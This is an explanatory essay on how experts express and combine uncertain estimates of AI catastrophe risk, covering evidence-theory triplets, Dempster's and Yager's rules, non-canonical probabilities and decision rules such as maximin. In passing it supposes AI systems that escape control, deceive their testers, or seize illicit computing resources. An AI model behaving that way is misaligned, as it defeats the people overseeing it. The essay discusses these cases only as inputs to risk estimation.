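Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks that experts should report the evidence for a catastrophe separately from the evidence against it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a six-sided die that someone has only half seen. One of the three visible sides has a star, two are blank, and the other three are unknown. The person can describe the chance of rolling a star in three ways:

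- The Belief is 1/6, because one side definitely has a star.
- The probability is about 1/3, if the unseen sides are like the seen ones.
- The Plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides definitely have no star.

In evidence theory, Belief is the weight of evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is one minus the weight of evidence against it. The gap between them is due to ignorance. If someone had seen all six sides of a fair die, Belief, probability and Plausibility would be the same number for any claim about how it will land.

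Lohn also describes a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The testimony supports an 80% Belief that he is guilty. The other 20% is not evidence that he is innocent, because an unreliable witness may still have named the right man. Without other evidence, the Plausibility of his guilt is 100%.

An expert could describe the risk of an AI catastrophe with three numbers that add up to one: *C* for certainty that it will happen, *N* for certainty that it won't, and *I* for ignorance. Belief is *C*, and Plausibility is *C* + *I*. For example, if you can see only three faces of a die, and one of them has a star, the triplet for rolling a star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

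Lohn uses these triplets to show that a single probability can have very different meanings. The concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study began with a median of 25% for an existential catastrophe from AI. An expert who says 25% could mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], a well-informed judgement that catastrophe probably won't happen, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which is almost complete ignorance. The Plausibility of catastrophe is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second.

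Both triplets yield 25% because Lohn converts them to a probability with the formula

*p* = *C* / (*C* + *N*),

which leaves out ignorance altogether. It assumes that what the expert doesn't know would favour catastrophe in the same proportion as what the expert does know. This is reasonable for a die if the unseen sides are probably like the seen ones. It is much less reasonable when the known part is 0.4% of the total. If *C* rose from 0.001 to 0.002 and ignorance fell to match, the probability would jump from 25% to 40%.

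Lohn adds that ignorance is effectively a uniform prior of 0.5, but that leads to a different answer. Splitting the ignorance in [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe gives

0.001 + 0.996/2 = 49.9%.

The same triplet can mean 25% or about 50%, depending on how one treats the ignorance. The 25% figure extrapolates from almost no evidence, and the 50% figure relies on the principle of indifference.

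This also weakens one of Lohn's more surprising results, that the sceptical and concerned groups could have had the same Belief in catastrophe even though their probabilities were 250 times apart. The sceptics' triplet could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. His formula converts these to probabilities of 0.1% and 25%, but splitting the ignorance evenly gives 25% and 50%. Lohn thinks the two groups' Beliefs probably differed anyway, because the concerned group had arguments for expecting a catastrophe and the sceptics had arguments against it.

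### Combining two experts

Evidence theory also has rules for combining experts. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, and each is certain of no catastrophe for the remainder. Their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying each part of one triplet by each part of the other gives

both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03,

both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68,

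they conflict: (0.15 × 0.8) + (0.85 × 0.2) = 0.29.

Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so the combined triplet is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other numbers by 0.71 so they add up to one, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0].

The result also depends on what the experts meant by the other 85% and 80%, which might express ignorance, and on how much the analyst trusts them. An analyst might trust each expert only 30% and count the other 70% as ignorance.

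| Interpretation of "15%" and "20%" | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

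Dempster's rule combines expert estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which is lower than either. The rule treats the experts as independent sources and in effect starts from 50%, so each estimate counts as fresh evidence against catastrophe. If both experts had started from a shared base rate of 15%, the first would have added nothing and the second would have raised the combined estimate to 20%. AI experts have mostly read the same arguments, so they are far from independent. For experts who share evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging, which here gives about 17%.

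Dempster's rule can also give absurd results when experts conflict strongly. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a 1% chance of a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, so Dempster's rule assigns it 100%. Yager's rule would instead assign 99.99% to ignorance. Lohn accepts that no rule is always best and that having several rules that give different answers is an important shortcoming.

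The computer scientist Judea Pearl has often criticised the theory. Lohn cites him in warning that Belief and Plausibility can't always be read as the lower and upper limits of a probability, particularly when they come from combining conflicting evidence. For example, combining the two experts' estimates with Dempster's rule puts both limits at 4.2%, well below either estimate. According to Lohn, even Pearl praises Belief and Plausibility as "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". But a good description of the evidence doesn't by itself provide a good way to decide what to do about it.

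Lohn's practical advice doesn't depend on the formulas. He wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. The answers would distinguish the well-informed 25% estimate from the uninformed one. They would still be subjective, and experts have much less practice giving them than giving probabilities. Lohn also expects that high Plausibility might lead to more aggressive policies. That could be a mistake if officials take "99.7% plausible" to mean "very likely", when it may only mean that nobody knows much.

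### Theories that predict the same history

Experts who start with different probabilities should come to agree as evidence accumulates, if the evidence favours one view over the other. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay, argues that the evidence about AI may not favour either view. The essay calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks reach roughly the same number from the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical even if nobody has seen one, because observations of orbits force astronomers to agree.

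The argument uses Bayes's theorem in the form

new odds = old odds × P(evidence, on theory A) / P(evidence, on theory B).

Suppose theory A predicts that AI systems will stay under control until they far surpass people and will then often escape it, while theory B predicts that they will stay under control throughout. Until AI reaches that point, both theories predict the same uneventful history, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between them don't change. If the chance of catastrophe is 50% under A and 0.1% under B, a person who is 90% confident in A estimates the risk at 45%, and a person who is 10% confident in A estimates it at 5.1%. Another quiet year doesn't narrow the gap between their estimates. Quiet years are more informative about nuclear war, because they are evidence against a high constant yearly risk.

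The essay argues that considering many moderate theories as well may not bring the estimates closer, because people usually give simpler theories more credence, and what seems simple depends on the framework. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building superintelligent AI to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, while Yudkowsky has compared it to an approaching asteroid. Theories that are simple in one of these frameworks may be complicated in the other, so changing frameworks can shift credence from one group of theories to another.

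New evidence may even widen disagreement about a risk. If an AI system finds many previously unknown security flaws in software, one person may conclude that AI is advancing faster than people can control it. Another may expect the shock to lead to better regulation and conclude that the risk has fallen.

The essay adds that some definitions of catastrophe make the problem worse. If catastrophe means the *permanent* loss of humanity's potential, no finite record can confirm that it has happened, because humanity might still recover later. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which counts deaths within five years, avoids this difficulty.

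A reader of the essay objected that there is plenty of relevant evidence. The reader argued that aliens whose planet had never been hit by a meteor could still use physics to predict the result if they saw an object the size of the Moon heading towards them. In the same way, people can learn from what they know about algorithms, economics and politics, and an ideal reasoner could use this everyday evidence to settle the question. The essay's author replied that the aliens agree about how impacts work, whereas people disagree about how an AI catastrophe would come about. Even a large amount of evidence doesn't help unless it is more probable under some of the rival theories than under others.

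The author's logic is right, but the assumption that the ratio stays near 1 seems too strong. Real theories about AI differ over things observable before any catastrophe, such as how often AI systems deceive their testers and whether companies delay a release when they find a problem. If theory A gives each of 20 independent observations a probability 1.2 times as high as theory B does, the combined ratio is about 38. The author says that a good theory can be adjusted to fit whatever has happened so far, but a theory adjusted afterwards deserves less credit than one that predicted the observation.

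So far, though, people have agreed on few observations that would settle the matter. Even the answer to one of the best questions from the 2023 study would, on average, have barely narrowed the gap between the sceptical and concerned groups. The essay recommends that rival camps agree in advance on warning signs and on whether each sign would raise or lower the risk. One example is an AI system that acquires $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. If both camps agreed that this would raise the risk but gave it different probabilities, either outcome would favour one camp over the other.

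### One decision without a single probability

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit, a catastrophe costs 1,000, and the precaution is certain to prevent it. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, the expected loss without the precaution is 1,000*p*, so the precaution is worth its cost when *p* is above 0.1%. If *p* is somewhere between 0.01% and 10%, that loss is between 0.1 and 100 units.

| Rule | Probability used | Loss without precaution | Take the precaution? |
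|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at the midpoint | 5% | 50 | Yes |
| Expected value at the geometric mean | 0.32% | 3.2 | Yes |
| Expected value at a low best estimate | 0.05% | 0.5 | No |
| Maximin | 10% | 100 | Yes |
| Ellsberg's rule, with *w* = 1/4 | 0.05% and 10% | 25.4 | Yes |
| Agreement across the whole range | 0.01% to 10% | 0.1 to 100 | Undecided |

Calculating an expected value requires someone to choose a single probability from the range, which brings back all the problems of justifying one. Here the precaution is worth taking at both the midpoint and the geometric mean, but if it cost 10 units, it would be worth taking only at the midpoint.

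Maximin means choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. The decision therefore depends entirely on the top of the range, 10%, which may be the least certain number in the problem. Someone who follows maximin would pay up to 100 units for the precaution even though the true risk might be 0.01%, and would do the same if the range were 9% to 10%.

Maximin doesn't always favour precautions, because they can be dangerous too. If restricting AI had between a 0% and a 12% chance of causing an equally bad disaster, the worst case for restriction would be a loss of about 121 units, and maximin would favour leaving AI unrestricted. Cowen's argument that nobody can foresee the effects of restrictions either would then matter a great deal.

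Ellsberg's rule is a compromise, but it requires both a best estimate and a weight on the worst case. With a best estimate of 0.05%, any weight above about 0.5% justifies the precaution. Someone who uses a weight of one quarter acts here as if the probability were about 2.5%. Unlike an ordinary probability, this implied figure depends on which side of a bet the person is considering. In the urn example, the same person values a bet on black as if black had a 25% chance, but a bet against black as if black had a 42% chance.

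These results all depend on the precaution working. If it prevented only a tenth of catastrophes, it would be worth its cost only if the probability of catastrophe were above 1%, and expected value at the geometric mean would no longer favour it.

### Talking to people who handle uncertainty differently

Some people report the probability that follows from their own model of the world, while others first adjust it for flaws and gaps in the model that they can't identify. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* that this difference causes many misunderstandings about AI risk. In his example, someone reports a 90% credence in an AI catastrophe. The listener assumes this number already allows for unknown flaws and replies that nobody can predict the future so confidently, and the two end up arguing about forecasting instead of AI.

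Ngo suggests that people describe their models where they can, for example by saying that they see very few plausible ways for humanity to survive, rather than that everyone will die. When they do make claims about the world, Ngo recommends wording that would remain accurate if they made a larger or smaller allowance for unknown flaws in those models, such as "we're probably all going to die". Ngo also suggests that anyone who gives a number say whether it includes such an allowance.

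He thinks the clearest numerical form would be "X% true, Y% false, Z% Knightian uncertainty", much like Lohn's triplet. He says people often count the Z% as "false" when they think the other side has the burden of proof. That makes an unfamiliar risk look smaller without any evidence against it.

One commenter pointed out that doubting a model lowers a risk estimate only if the alternative to the model implies a lower risk. This also applies to Carlsmith's 5% estimate. Two people can therefore agree on how unreliable a model is and still disagree about the risk.

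Another commenter thought that many of these disputes are real disagreements about how to reason, not misunderstandings. Ngo accepted that such disagreements exist but doubted that they matter much once people discuss the details of AI. He also thought that Knightian uncertainty often has little effect on decisions, because the best strategy is usually the one that people's actual models support. That may be true of choosing between two research projects, but it is less true of deciding how much to spend on a precaution. A person whose model puts the risk at 0.05% would reject the 1-unit precaution above, but even a small allowance for the model being wrong could change their mind.
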